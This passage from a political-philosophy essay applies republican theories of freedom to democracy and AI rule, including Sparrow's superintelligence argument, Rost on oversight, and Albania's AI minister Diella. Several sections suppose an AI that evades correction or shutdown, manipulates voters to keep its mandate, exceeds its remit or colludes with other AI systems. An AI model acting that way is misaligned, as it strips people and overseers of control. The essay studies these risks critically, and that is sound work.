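If the original result is right, people benefit from having political rights rather than from using them. Life satisfaction was no higher in cantons with higher turnout, and among cantons with the same rights, it tended to be lower in those that held more ballots. Frey and Stutzer suggest that frequent ballots may be a sign of a divided society. They measured turnout for whole cantons, so they could not tell whether voters were happier than nonvoters in the same canton. But the pattern fits a republican account of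 self-government better than a participatory one. A citizen who never signs a petition can still benefit from knowing that the government has to consider that she might.

The study also compares more democracy with less. Geneva had its own elected parliament and referendums, so the study cannot show how people would feel with no say at all.

### Does self-government have to be lived under?

A generation can pass on a constitution by writing it down, but that may not pass on the wish to keep it. Three studies examine whether that wish, or the stability it might bring, grows with experience of self-government.

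Persson and Tabellini (2009), in *Democratic Capital*, treat a country's experience of democracy as a stock of democratic capital that grows while the country is democratic and shrinks under autocracy. If 5 percent of it were lost each year, half would be gone after about 14 years of dictatorship and about 95 percent after 60. A country can also benefit from democratic capital abroad, which depends on how many of its neighbors are democracies and how close they are.

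Persson and Tabellini used records of political regimes and incomes in about 150 countries over 150 years to study democratic capital, which they measured by a country's past experience of democracy and how common democracy was among its neighbors. Democracies with more democratic capital were less likely to collapse, and autocracies with more of it were more likely to become democratic. They accounted for income because rich democracies rarely collapse and also tend to be old.

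Factors other than income could also make a democracy both old and stable. A country might have stayed democratic for a century because it has few ethnic divisions or because nobody wants to invade it, and it might remain democratic for the same reason. Its past would then predict its future without having caused it. The result for neighbors helps a little with this problem, because a country does not control its neighbors' history. But neighbors often share a culture, and they may also defend each other's governments.

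The role of neighbors suggests that people can benefit from democratic experience without having governed themselves, because they can see democracy working across the border. A people whose ancestors gave up self-government may therefore still benefit if their neighbors kept it.

*On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) uses about 380,000 survey responses from individuals in 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. It compares people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. They all had the same economy and current government, so neither could explain why some supported democracy more than others.

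Age is harder to rule out, because older people have often lived through more years of democracy and may hold different views anyway. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing countries that became democratic at different times. In a country that has been democratic for ten years, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old have both had ten years of democracy. In one that has been democratic for 40 years, the 30-year-old has had 30 years and the 60-year-old has had 40. If only age mattered, the gap in support between the two age groups should be the same in both countries, but if experience matters too, the older person's support should be relatively higher in the second.

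About eight and a half more years under democracy were associated with as large an increase in support for it as having a secondary rather than only a primary education. A new democracy may therefore be weakest when its citizens have had little time to get used to it.

However, for two people of the same age, more years under democracy means fewer years under another system. The result could show that living under democracy leads people to value it, or that dictatorships indoctrinate people against it and the effect fades. The difference matters for what a generation can pass on. If indoctrination explains the result, people who grew up under a ruler who left their opinions alone might support democracy without having lived in one.

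In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2021) used a similar comparison in more than 110 countries, but separated years under successful democracies from years under unsuccessful ones. They counted a democracy as successful if it delivered things like economic growth, peace, public services and control of corruption. Nearly all of the increase in support for democracy came from years under successful ones. People who had lived for a long time under a democracy that performed badly hardly supported democracy more than people with less experience of it.

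This finding makes the duty to pass on self-government more demanding, because a generation that keeps its elections and courts intact but governs badly may leave successors who can rule themselves but have little wish to keep that power. It also suggests that many people judge democracy by its results, as instrumentalists do, and might give it up for a system with better results. That would show how loyal they are to democracy, but they could be mistaken about what they would lose.

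Surveys of support are even weaker evidence of whether people can govern, because they measure only whether people approve of democracy. Someone can think democracy is the best form of government without knowing how a law passes or how to organize an election. The survival of democracies is closer to a test of ability, since citizens and officials have to act to stop a coup, but a democracy can survive for decades while governing poorly. Thompson's trustees would have to pass on competent control to the next generation, and none of the three studies measures it.

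## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree

Republicans object to uncontrolled power even when its holder uses it well, so their case for self-government does not depend on whether voting makes people happier or more cooperative. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this objection to a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

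Many people who worry about superintelligence want to solve the "Friendly AI" problem of making sure that such a system keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow thinks that even a complete solution would leave people enslaved.

### Sparrow's argument

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benevolent ruler who could interfere with people at will still has that power over them.
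2. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can check it.
3. People could not check a superintelligence.
4. Therefore even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree.

The claim that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree follows from Pettit's definition of domination. Under that definition, a pet with the run of the house is still dominated, because it has that freedom only as long as its owner allows it.

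The claim about checks lets republicans accept a government that its citizens control. Sparrow says that such a government's power is "hostage to reason". The government has to justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and they can stop it if it fails to convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A ruler who listened to every complaint and then did as it pleased would not be hostage to reason in this sense.

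Sparrow's argument assumes that people could not check a superintelligence, a claim he takes from the writers he is criticizing. They worry about its motives because they expect it to outwit any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, the only thing that would stop it from destroying humanity is that it doesn't want to. The argument is therefore awkward for them, but someone who thinks that people could keep a superintelligence under control can reject its premise.

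Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming. He concludes that if AI research might produce one, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He also allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see this as a threat and not a promise. He identifies a drawback of benevolent AI rule but does not say how to weigh it against benefits such as the end of most disease.

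### The eyeball test and the pets

People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference because of the other's power to interfere. A tenant who has to laugh at her landlord's jokes in case he evicts her fails it. Sparrow observes that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its cameras would reassure nobody. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. People would also find it harder to plan, since they would always have to consider how the superintelligence might react.

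Sparrow uses the eyeball test to tell whether people feel dominated, and therefore whether they are, if they usually judge their relationships correctly. Frank Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give it a narrower use. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone. If she had measles, this shows that she has recovered, but it does not show that measles caused the spots. The eyeball test likewise shows whether someone has enough protection against an agent that is able to interfere with her, but not whether the agent has that ability.

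People have a reason to pander to a ruler only if pandering might work. If a superintelligence treated flatterers and critics exactly alike, and everyone knew this, nobody would gain anything by flattering it. By Pettit's definition its subjects would still have a master, but they would have no reason for the servility that makes masters so repellent in republican writing. Sparrow would answer that the superintelligence might change how it treats them. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns what the ruler will do, and Sparrow's argument was supposed to work even if the ruler never did anything wrong.

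The comparison with pets could also support the opposite conclusion. People keep dogs on leads near traffic because dogs don't understand traffic, and few think this wrongs the dog. If humans understood the world as poorly as dogs do, relative to a superintelligence, perhaps it would be right to restrain them too. To resist this, Sparrow needs to say that an adult's right to run her own life depends on her own abilities, not on how they compare with those of the most intelligent agent around. That seems right, since nobody loses the right to manage her own money because an economist would manage it better. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people who know better are therefore entitled to rule, and Rost (2026) borrows it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

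### Could the right design keep people free?

Sparrow considers several kinds of superintelligence that might seem to leave people free, including one that would interfere with people only when this was in their interests. Pettit originally described interference as arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A friendly AI's interference would track those interests, so perhaps it would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because nothing forces him to follow his subjects' interests and they could not resist if he stopped.

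Under another design, people would deliberate and decide, and the AI would only carry out their decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed something similar. Sparrow thinks the idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But a superintelligent executive would obey only as long as it chose to. It would be like a general who has always followed parliament's orders but whose army could easily seize the capital.

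A third possibility is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that people would still be subject to the AI's will because it could harm them if it wanted to.

He concludes that freedom would require an AI that *cannot* act against human interests, presumably because its design makes it unable to want to. He has three doubts about this. A machine with such limits might not count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent. People probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. If they did, they would lock in the machine's idea of their interests, which might differ from their own.

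Pettit's theory allows for this last design. According to Simpson, Pettit wrote in 2008 that a check inside a powerful agent can remove domination if it is disabling "as a phobia is". Suppose one landlord stays out of his tenant's flat because he respects her privacy, and another stays out because his tenant has a dog and he has a phobia of dogs. The respectful landlord could change his mind tomorrow, but the frightened one is unable to go in. A superintelligence that could rewrite its own motives but never chose to would be like the respectful landlord, and one that was unable to rewrite them would be like the frightened one.

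Sparrow doubts that a machine with built-in limits would be an agent, but this does not help his argument. Phobias limit what people can do, and people with phobias are still agents. And if the limits did mean that the machine was not an agent, it could not dominate anyone, because on Pettit's definition only agents can dominate.

His doubt about a fixed idea of human interests is much stronger, because a ruler can interfere with people without harming them. Suppose a superintelligence that cannot want to hurt anyone decides that mountaineering is too dangerous and closes the mountains. Even if it is right about the danger, the climbers live under a rule they had no part in making and cannot change. To leave them free, the designers would have to make the machine unable to want to override what people decide, including a decision to alter it or switch it off.

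Such an AI would be like the obedient executive, except that it could not stop obeying. If anyone could build it, it would not dominate the people it served. Sparrow's answer therefore works against an AI that cannot want to harm people, but not against one that cannot disobey them. His only reply to the second case is that nobody could make such limits hold, which is a claim about engineering rather than freedom.

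It also matters whom the machine obeys. In Pettit's example, Bob keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard but does not dominate her, because she set the terms. If he withheld the key from her granddaughter 50 years later under the same terms, the granddaughter could fairly complain that she had never agreed to them. A generation that built its own idea of the good into a ruler that could not be changed would leave its successors in the granddaughter's position.

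### If possible interference is enough, is anyone free?

Simpson's objection to Pettit, that a people strong enough to control its government could also crush any one citizen, is part of a more general problem. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do so alone. If all three are benevolent, the slave is safe, but only because of their goodwill. Simpson then describes a young Dalit, a member of a group that upper castes treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Mobs lynched Dalits for this within living memory. The young man could fight off one attacker but not several. His neighbors have all come to reject the caste system, and only their convictions protect him. If a master's kindness does not make his slave free, it seems the villagers' good principles cannot make the Dalit free either.

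The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes the same point in a question that Pettit (2026) quotes in *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a seminar at New York University. Kolodny asks whether you would be encroached on if every other will were set on encroaching on you. The answer seems to be yes for everybody, including kings and generals. Domination would then be inescapable, and Sparrow's argument would lose most of its force, because people would already have had masters before a superintelligence became one.

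Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many pairs of people living nearby could attack her if they worked together. But two people are able to attack her together only if both want to, each knows the other wants to, and they know of a way to do it. In a decent society, would-be attackers have trouble even finding each other, because asking a neighbor to join in is risky. A Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early 20th century was in a different position. If the white customers all knew the others would support anyone who ordered him out, they dominated him even if they sat quietly drinking their coffee.

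Pettit now puts this as a distinction between two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* some agent to interfere with you, that agent already has power over you. If it is only possible *that* such an agent will come to exist, you should worry only in proportion to how likely that is. He thinks a people can be able to restrain its government without being able to turn on a single citizen, much as drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

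This answers the case of the jogger, but not so clearly that of the three masters, who could agree to act together in one short conversation. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have good reason to fear such masters and defer to them, but they say the reason would be the probability of the masters' teaming up. Until the masters are able to act together, on this view, they do not dominate him as a group. It is strange to say that three men do not dominate a slave who has to flatter them because they have not yet had that conversation. The view also uses probability to explain some of what republicans wanted to explain by power.

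Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, favors a different reply, drawing on Gädeke's work. On this view, someone's ability to interfere with you at will is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. The villagers might then pass, depending on what remains of the caste system around them.

None of these replies would excuse a superintelligence that already governed a country. It would need no accomplices, it could interfere immediately, and the inequality of power would last. But nobody is unfree today merely because someone may build such a system.

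A group of AI systems set up to restrain one another would be harder to judge. Under Lovett and Pettit's conditions, they would dominate people together if they could easily discover a shared aim and agree on how to act on it. Systems that communicated constantly might meet those conditions within seconds, so having several would protect people only if something prevented them from colluding.

### Domination or subordination?

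Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls their concern with domination an unstable mixture of two other concerns, protection from invasion and opposition to social hierarchy. He stresses the complaint about subordination, which means being another person's inferior.

As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, subordination requires an inequality of power or standing that affects how the two people relate. The stronger may use or welcome the power, or the weaker may submit to it. The inequality matters less if it is brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life, as a referee's authority over a player is.

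Pettit answers that slavery and caste involve too many wrongs to show which complaint is basic. He also objects that good attitudes alone could end subordination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald felt only goodwill toward her and regretted having this power, she would no longer be subordinate to him, though he could still stop her from doing as she liked. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, which would make her partly to blame if it continued. Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law.

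Both philosophers write about people and states, but their views have very different consequences for a ruler that is neither. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. A state's officials can therefore be someone's superiors, though the state as such cannot, because, in a phrase of his that Pettit quotes, the state is "other people" once "the robes and badges are stripped away". A superintelligence that answered to nobody would have no other people behind it. Its subjects would be equally powerless, and none would rank below another.

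On Kolodny's account, people could therefore object to an AI government that took orders from a company's directors, since everyone else would be subordinate to them. But people could not complain of inferiority under an AI government that took orders from no one. They could still object if the system injured them or left them poor, which a benevolent one would not do.

This result is surprising because Sparrow most fears the system that nobody controls. A defender of Kolodny could say that people don't feel humiliated by an earthquake, but an earthquake, unlike such a system, doesn't receive petitions and reject them. According to Pettit, Kolodny makes the restriction partly because he thinks it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. That is plausible for a ministry but much less so for a single system that people talk to every day and may come to grovel to.

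Pettit holds that any agent can dominate. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings, so companies and states qualify. A superintelligence that made and revised its own plans would easily meet this definition, though some philosophers deny that a machine without a will can dominate anyone.

He describes three ways for a state to dominate its citizens: by confining them within its borders, by treating like cases differently, and by choosing the laws at its own discretion. A benevolent superintelligence could avoid the first two by letting anyone leave and applying its laws without favoritism, but it would still have complete discretion over the laws.

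Pettit also offers a "tough-luck test". Someone who hates a public decision, such as one to build a prison behind her house, should have good reason to think she was unlucky and not the victim of a hostile will. An impartial AI might give her better reason to think so than any parliament could. But Pettit applies the test to systems in which citizens share control equally, and without that condition a good king's rule could pass it. He and a defender of AI rule could therefore agree completely about how fairly the superintelligence treats people and still disagree about whether those people are free.

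### Can people check a ruler they do not understand?

Citizens might keep a legal power to overrule or dismiss the superintelligence, but Rost concludes that a formal power of override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Rost reaches this conclusion even for an arrangement with many safeguards. The system has authority in one limited field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties, and it at least tries to do its job. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it.

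Rost compares overseeing a superintelligence with overseeing a central bank. Few legislators could run a central bank, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the leaders explain their decisions badly, legislators can still judge the results. With a superintelligence, these checks would tend to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves.

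Better access to a superintelligence's reasoning might not solve the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. The program was opaque because its developer kept the method secret, but anyone with access could have understood it. A superintelligence might reason in ways no human could follow even with full access. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and thinks only new political theory could deal with it.

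People can sometimes judge an expert by results alone. Airline passengers don't need to understand aerodynamics to notice crashes. But a superintelligence that governed a whole society would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also be able to influence the statistics by which people judged it. Rost therefore suggests limiting such systems to fields where people can assess the results.

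Those limits might not last, because voters can remove them one at a time. A parliament that sees the system succeed in one field has a reason to give it another. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate, do well and receive approval afterward. Even if each extension were democratic, citizens could end up with very little left to decide.

Rost needs to distinguish being able to use a check from being able to use it wisely. People are not in a ruler's power merely because they don't understand it. A patient who knows no medicine can still dismiss her surgeon. Likewise, if citizens could switch off the superintelligence for any reason or none, and it could not stop them, it would govern only as long as they allowed it, even if switching it off would usually be foolish.

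A superintelligence might be able to stop people from correcting it but choose not to, because it valued accepting correction or had concluded that keeping their trust was the best policy. Its subjects would then be relying on its goodwill, which a republican does not count as a check. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, once he had dealt with the emergency, but he lived among people who could have punished him for refusing. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from anyone. Only a limit it could not get around would count as a check, and Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated one for a system that capable.

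A working off switch would also be useless if the superintelligence controlled what people believed. Pettit counts deceiving people about their options as interference. A system that could persuade voters of almost anything could win every vote on its renewal, and they would have no way of knowing whether it had told them the truth. To check its power, voters would need sources of information it did not control and enough understanding to use them.

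Rost considers the objection that this result is rigged, because the standards come from theories about humans governing humans, and replies that the same standards yield mixed results for existing institutions. Rost also thinks Pettit's theory was never meant to explain how people could contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are. But Pettit's account of what makes a group able to act does apply here. Étienne de La Boétie argued in the 16th century that a despot's subjects keep him in power by obeying and could bring him down just by stopping. Pettit disagrees, because subjects without a common plan cannot count on one another to stop obeying.

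By the same reasoning, citizens with a legal right to dismiss a superintelligence have the power to do so only if they know how and expect others to join in. Lovett and Pettit warn that citizens of an apathetic democracy may be unable to resist their government, because anyone who protested would be alone. If decades of excellent government made people lose interest in politics, as Mill expected under a good despot, they could lose their check on the superintelligence even if no one repealed it and the system did nothing to weaken it. A generation that wanted its successors to keep the check might have to make them practice governing without the system, perhaps by switching it off for a month every few years.

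## Albania's AI minister and the automation of public offices

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. He said it would oversee all public procurement, the buying of goods, services and buildings with public money. No government has installed the kind of superintelligence Sparrow fears, and Diella is far less capable, but its appointment raises the more immediate question of whether people are freer when a machine makes decisions that officials used to make.

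### From chatbot to minister

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*). The agency reports directly to the prime minister, according to Anliker, a journalist for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

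Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", since nobody could bribe Diella, frighten it or ask it for a favor. The promise was appealing because corruption cases had reached senior politicians. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) notes that the mayor of Tirana was in jail on corruption charges at the time, a former president was in prison on similar charges, and a former deputy prime minister was on the run.

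Earlier AI politicians had mostly been publicity stunts. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* mentions a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who claimed to be putting AI on the ballot and won 327 of about 11,500 votes. It also mentions a Romanian "AI councilor" whose supposedly live conversation with the prime minister was staged. Kayser-Bril thought Diella was different because procurement involves real decisions about a lot of money.

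Diella may not have made any of those decisions yet. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that, according to Rama, Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how oversight would work. Officials remain in charge of the contracts until it does.

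In December 2025, prosecutors placed two of the officials closest to the Diella project, AKSHI's director and deputy director, under house arrest. They accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. More than €40 million in assets is subject to seizure. By August 2026 the director and her deputy faced charges, though prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. The contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders.

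### What the Constitutional Court decided

Diella's title comes from clauses in two presidential decrees of September 2025, one appointing Rama prime minister and the other appointing his cabinet. The clauses made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual ministry. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike them down. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry, given Rama a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law, and bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers.

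The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints its statement, which considers three powers the court might have used:

- It can review general rules, but the clauses affected only Rama and created no new powers or institutions.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government about their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and none had directly harmed them.
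- It can review whether an official is eligible for office, but in this case there was no official.

Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the full reasoning, which the court published a month later. According to the court, Diella is a program without legal capacity that government bodies use to process data in public tenders. The rules about who may be a minister don't apply to it because it is not a minister. The court also found that it is not a ministry, because it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

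The court also held, as a general principle, that using AI cannot change who holds public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace those powers. In law, then, Albanians have not handed over any public powers, and the AI minister is software that the prime minister uses.

This is only partly reassuring, because the court was looking for a transfer of legal power, and software can gain influence without one. Suppose Diella starts ranking bids, and a tired official approves whatever ranking it produces. Legally, the official would have made the decision. If she and all her colleagues did this for ten years, the software would in effect be awarding Albania's public contracts, but there would still be no transfer of legal power for a court to review.

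### The Emirates, where voters had nothing to lose

The United Arab Emirates has involved AI more directly in lawmaking than Albania has. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an AI system to help draft and revise legislation. Officials expected the system to make the process up to 70 percent faster. Two months later Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

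Emiratis already had no electoral control over their lawmakers. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president. The Federal National Council only advises, and half of its 40 members are appointed, while voters selected by the rulers elect the other half. Emiratis who dislike the new cabinet adviser cannot vote against the government or join a protest against it, while Albanians who dislike Diella can vote against Rama's party or join a protest like the one in June 2026, when tens of thousands of people in Tirana demanded his resignation.

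Automation makes a difference even to people who already have a master. It might protect a shopkeeper from the whims of the official who renews her license. But rulers depend on officials, who can delay or quietly refuse to carry out orders, and a ruler who needs fewer officials has less to fear from them. Emiratis who wanted to govern themselves in 2060 might find that harder if the state needed few people to run it.

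### The case for replacing officials

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that republicans should welcome automation of the sort Rama promised. They discuss applying the law, not making it, and use "rule by automation" to mean replacing officials' discretion with an automated process. A camera that fines drivers for running red lights is a simple example.

Sparks and Jayaram object to the discretion that laws leave to officials. Police may be allowed to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if the public adopted this standard fairly and people can challenge a search afterward, the officer in the street decides whether a bulging coat pocket is suspicious. Pettit thinks such discretion is compatible with freedom if people can contest it, have good reason to trust the officials, and share equal control over the law behind it. Sparks and Jayaram think the person with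 the bulging pocket is still at the officer's mercy. They add that Pettit's conditions are hard to meet, especially the requirement that people have good reason to trust the police.

They give three reasons why automation would reduce domination. First, an automated system is not an agent and has no will, so a person whose case it decides is not subject to anybody's will. Second, it applies the same rule to everyone, which makes decisions more consistent and, if the rule is public, lets people plan around it. Third, nobody has to grovel to it, since being charming or rude doesn't change the fine a driver gets from a traffic camera.

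These reasons apply better to a traffic camera than to Diella, which runs on a large language model. Such a model may score the same bid differently if someone rewords it, or even resubmits it unchanged. Bidders would have no reason to flatter the system, but they would soon learn what kind of writing scores well. Writing to suit the model is less degrading than flattering an official, so it counts as progress by the eyeball test, but it would not give Albania better roads.

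The claim that automated systems are not agents is also weaker than it was. Sparks and Jayaram say in a footnote that their argument would not cover highly advanced AI with the equivalent of a will, a possibility they considered remote. AI systems now carry out long tasks and adjust as circumstances change, which brings them closer to being agents in Pettit's sense. A program that ran a whole procurement budget, deciding what to buy and renegotiating when suppliers were late, might qualify as an agent, though one that scores a single bid at a time hardly does.

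How much discretion officials lose depends on which step the machine takes over. Suppose officials score bids for a road out of 100, with 70 points for price and 30 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 70 points for price, and every other bid gets 70 times the lowest price divided by its own price. If one company bids €10 million and another €11 million, the second gets 63.6 points and is 6.4 behind. A corrupt official can't change the price scores, because a formula sets them, but he can make the more expensive company win by giving it seven more points for quality than its rival.

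Software that scored quality would take this power away from him, which is a real gain. But he might still write the requirements to suit a friend, for instance by insisting that bidders own an asphalt plant within 20 kilometers of the road, or wait to see who was likely to bid before deciding how much price should count. Removing all his discretion would require automating the decisions about which road to build and what it should be like, which go beyond applying the law.

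### The conditions

An automated system may simply carry out the wishes of whoever sets it up. Sparks and Jayaram reply that such a system is still better than letting officials decide case by case, because anyone who fixes the criteria in advance can no longer treat each person however they like. They quote Frank Lovett, who thinks that public rules reduce domination even when the powerful wrote them, since people then know what to expect and can stop currying favor. If Lovett is right, such rules would also leave the Emirati shopkeeper less dominated.

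But they accept that most republicans want more than this, so they set conditions. The people's representatives, or their delegates, should adopt the system. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions. And it should weigh only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. Their example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If the customers have no say over who runs the bank, can't appeal, and face criteria that serve the bank's interests, the algorithm only imposes the bankers' will.

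Diella does not clearly meet any of the conditions. Rama leads an elected government, but the decrees came from the president. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition was partly responsible for this, but the people's representatives still did not make a considered decision about what the system should do. The government has also said too little about the factors Diella will weigh to judge whether they are acceptable.

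Contestation is the most troubling of the three. As long as officials award the contracts, a losing bidder can presumably appeal as before. But according to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software that scored bids impartially would not have protected him, because bidders need police, courts and a press that make it safe to appeal, and no procurement system can provide these.

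Sparks and Jayaram note that an appeal to a human brings discretion back. They say this may be a reason to automate appeals too, though they think automating only the initial decision would already help. Automating appeals seems unwise. If AKSHI built both systems, the second could repeat the first one's mistakes, and the bidder would have nobody to persuade. An appeal judge has power over the people who come before her, but she must hear their arguments, and a higher court can overrule her.

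### Domination by a system, and by its builders

Some republicans doubt that removing the official's will is enough to end domination, because they think domination can exist without a dominating agent. Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society who could overpower any man or woman there. She argues that he does not dominate the men, because the law would punish him effectively for attacking them, whereas the women have a weaker standing whether or not he ever turns up. She calls this systemic domination.

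Procurement rules could work in the same way. Suppose a country requires bidders to have ten years' experience of public contracts, but its government refused for decades to hire companies owned by a despised minority. An unprejudiced machine that followed the rule exactly would shut those companies out, just as a prejudiced official would.

Sparks and Jayaram concede that if Gädeke is right, republicans have no special reason to prefer automation, but they think people who care about social equality still have one. Officials can twist a rule in bad faith, while an automated system has no ends of its own, and its designers can restrict it to relevant factors. This is true, but it only helps if the rules are fair. In the example, automation would remove a biased official but leave the ten-year requirement in place.

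Sparks and Jayaram also borrow an argument from Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws inherited from the dead. The dead have no continuing social relations with us, so they can't be our superiors, and nobody alive ranks above anybody else for having written the laws. Jefferson regarded old laws as an imposition because the living had not made them, which this argument treats as an advantage. Sparks and Jayaram think the same argument applies to automated systems. Life under such systems would resemble life under the deity's algorithm that Lovett and Zuehl imagine, where everyone is equal and nobody governs.

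A more practical worry is that automation moves power from the officials who used to decide to the people who build and run the system. The philosopher Jonne Maas argues in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022) that people affected by such systems depend on those who develop and use them, and that this dependence is domination when nobody can hold the developers and users to account. On this view, developers and users can dominate people through a machine that has no will of its own.

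AKSHI is a good example of this. Suppose 200 officials each handle 20 tenders a year. A criminal group that wants to control all 4,000 tenders has to bribe or frighten 200 people, and any of them might expose it. If one system scores every bid, the group needs only one engineer who can alter it. Kayser-Bril warns that someone could change the code or tamper with the training data to favor certain companies, without leaving a trace. An opaque system might therefore lower the risk of being caught for corruption.

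One argument for automation is that auditors can test a machine in ways that would be difficult with 200 officials. They could enter the same bid 1,000 times under different company names to see whether the scores change, or rerun last year's tenders and look for odd results. A system that outsiders can test could well be harder to corrupt than a department of officials. But the auditors must be independent of the people they are checking, and an agency that reports to the prime minister cannot provide that independence by auditing itself.

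### Nobody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own argument. They expect most people would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One explanation is that a judge must live under the same law as the accused, or at least could have been in his place. They don't think this explanation is enough, because hardly anyone would call a country a democracy if it picked its lifelong rulers at random in childhood, even though anyone might have been a ruler.

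Sparks and Jayaram suggest that officials judge us and we judge them back. People can blame or resent an official, and she is likely to feel it. They can criticize a machine, but resenting it makes little sense. They can still blame its designers, but the further the designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say they never foresaw it. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to dealing with a clerk who has no discretion, when people can complain but have nobody to be angry with. They say that a society isn't like a marriage, so they are not sure how much this matters.

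It probably matters more in procurement than they suggest, because blame is one way voters control a government. When Rama announced the new minister, a Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame. A year later, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. The Constitutional Court's ruling at least rules out blaming Diella, because the prime minister, unlike a tool, can be held responsible. But voters cannot follow thousands of tenders, so they can punish Rama for a rigged one only if somebody is able to find out that it was rigged.

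### Danaher's argument about opacity

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher asks what happens to a government's legitimacy, its right to make binding decisions, when nobody can follow how it reaches them. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within it. Human officials can still hold every office in such a system.

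He distinguishes two worries that people often confuse. The first is about privacy, because governments collect and use personal data in secret. The second, which is his own concern and which he calls opacity, is that people may be unable to follow a system's reasoning at all. Rost calls this problem incomprehensibility.

Danaher models his argument on one that Estlund set out in order to resist it. If public decisions can be better or worse whatever procedure produces them, and some people are better at identifying the good ones, it seems that those people should rule. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

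1. The legitimacy of a public decision procedure depends partly on how good its results are.
2. For some decisions, algorithmic systems get better results than people do.
3. There is therefore a reason, based on legitimacy itself, to rely on those systems.
4. Legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand public decisions and take part in them.
5. The systems may be too complex for people to understand, which also limits how far people can take part.
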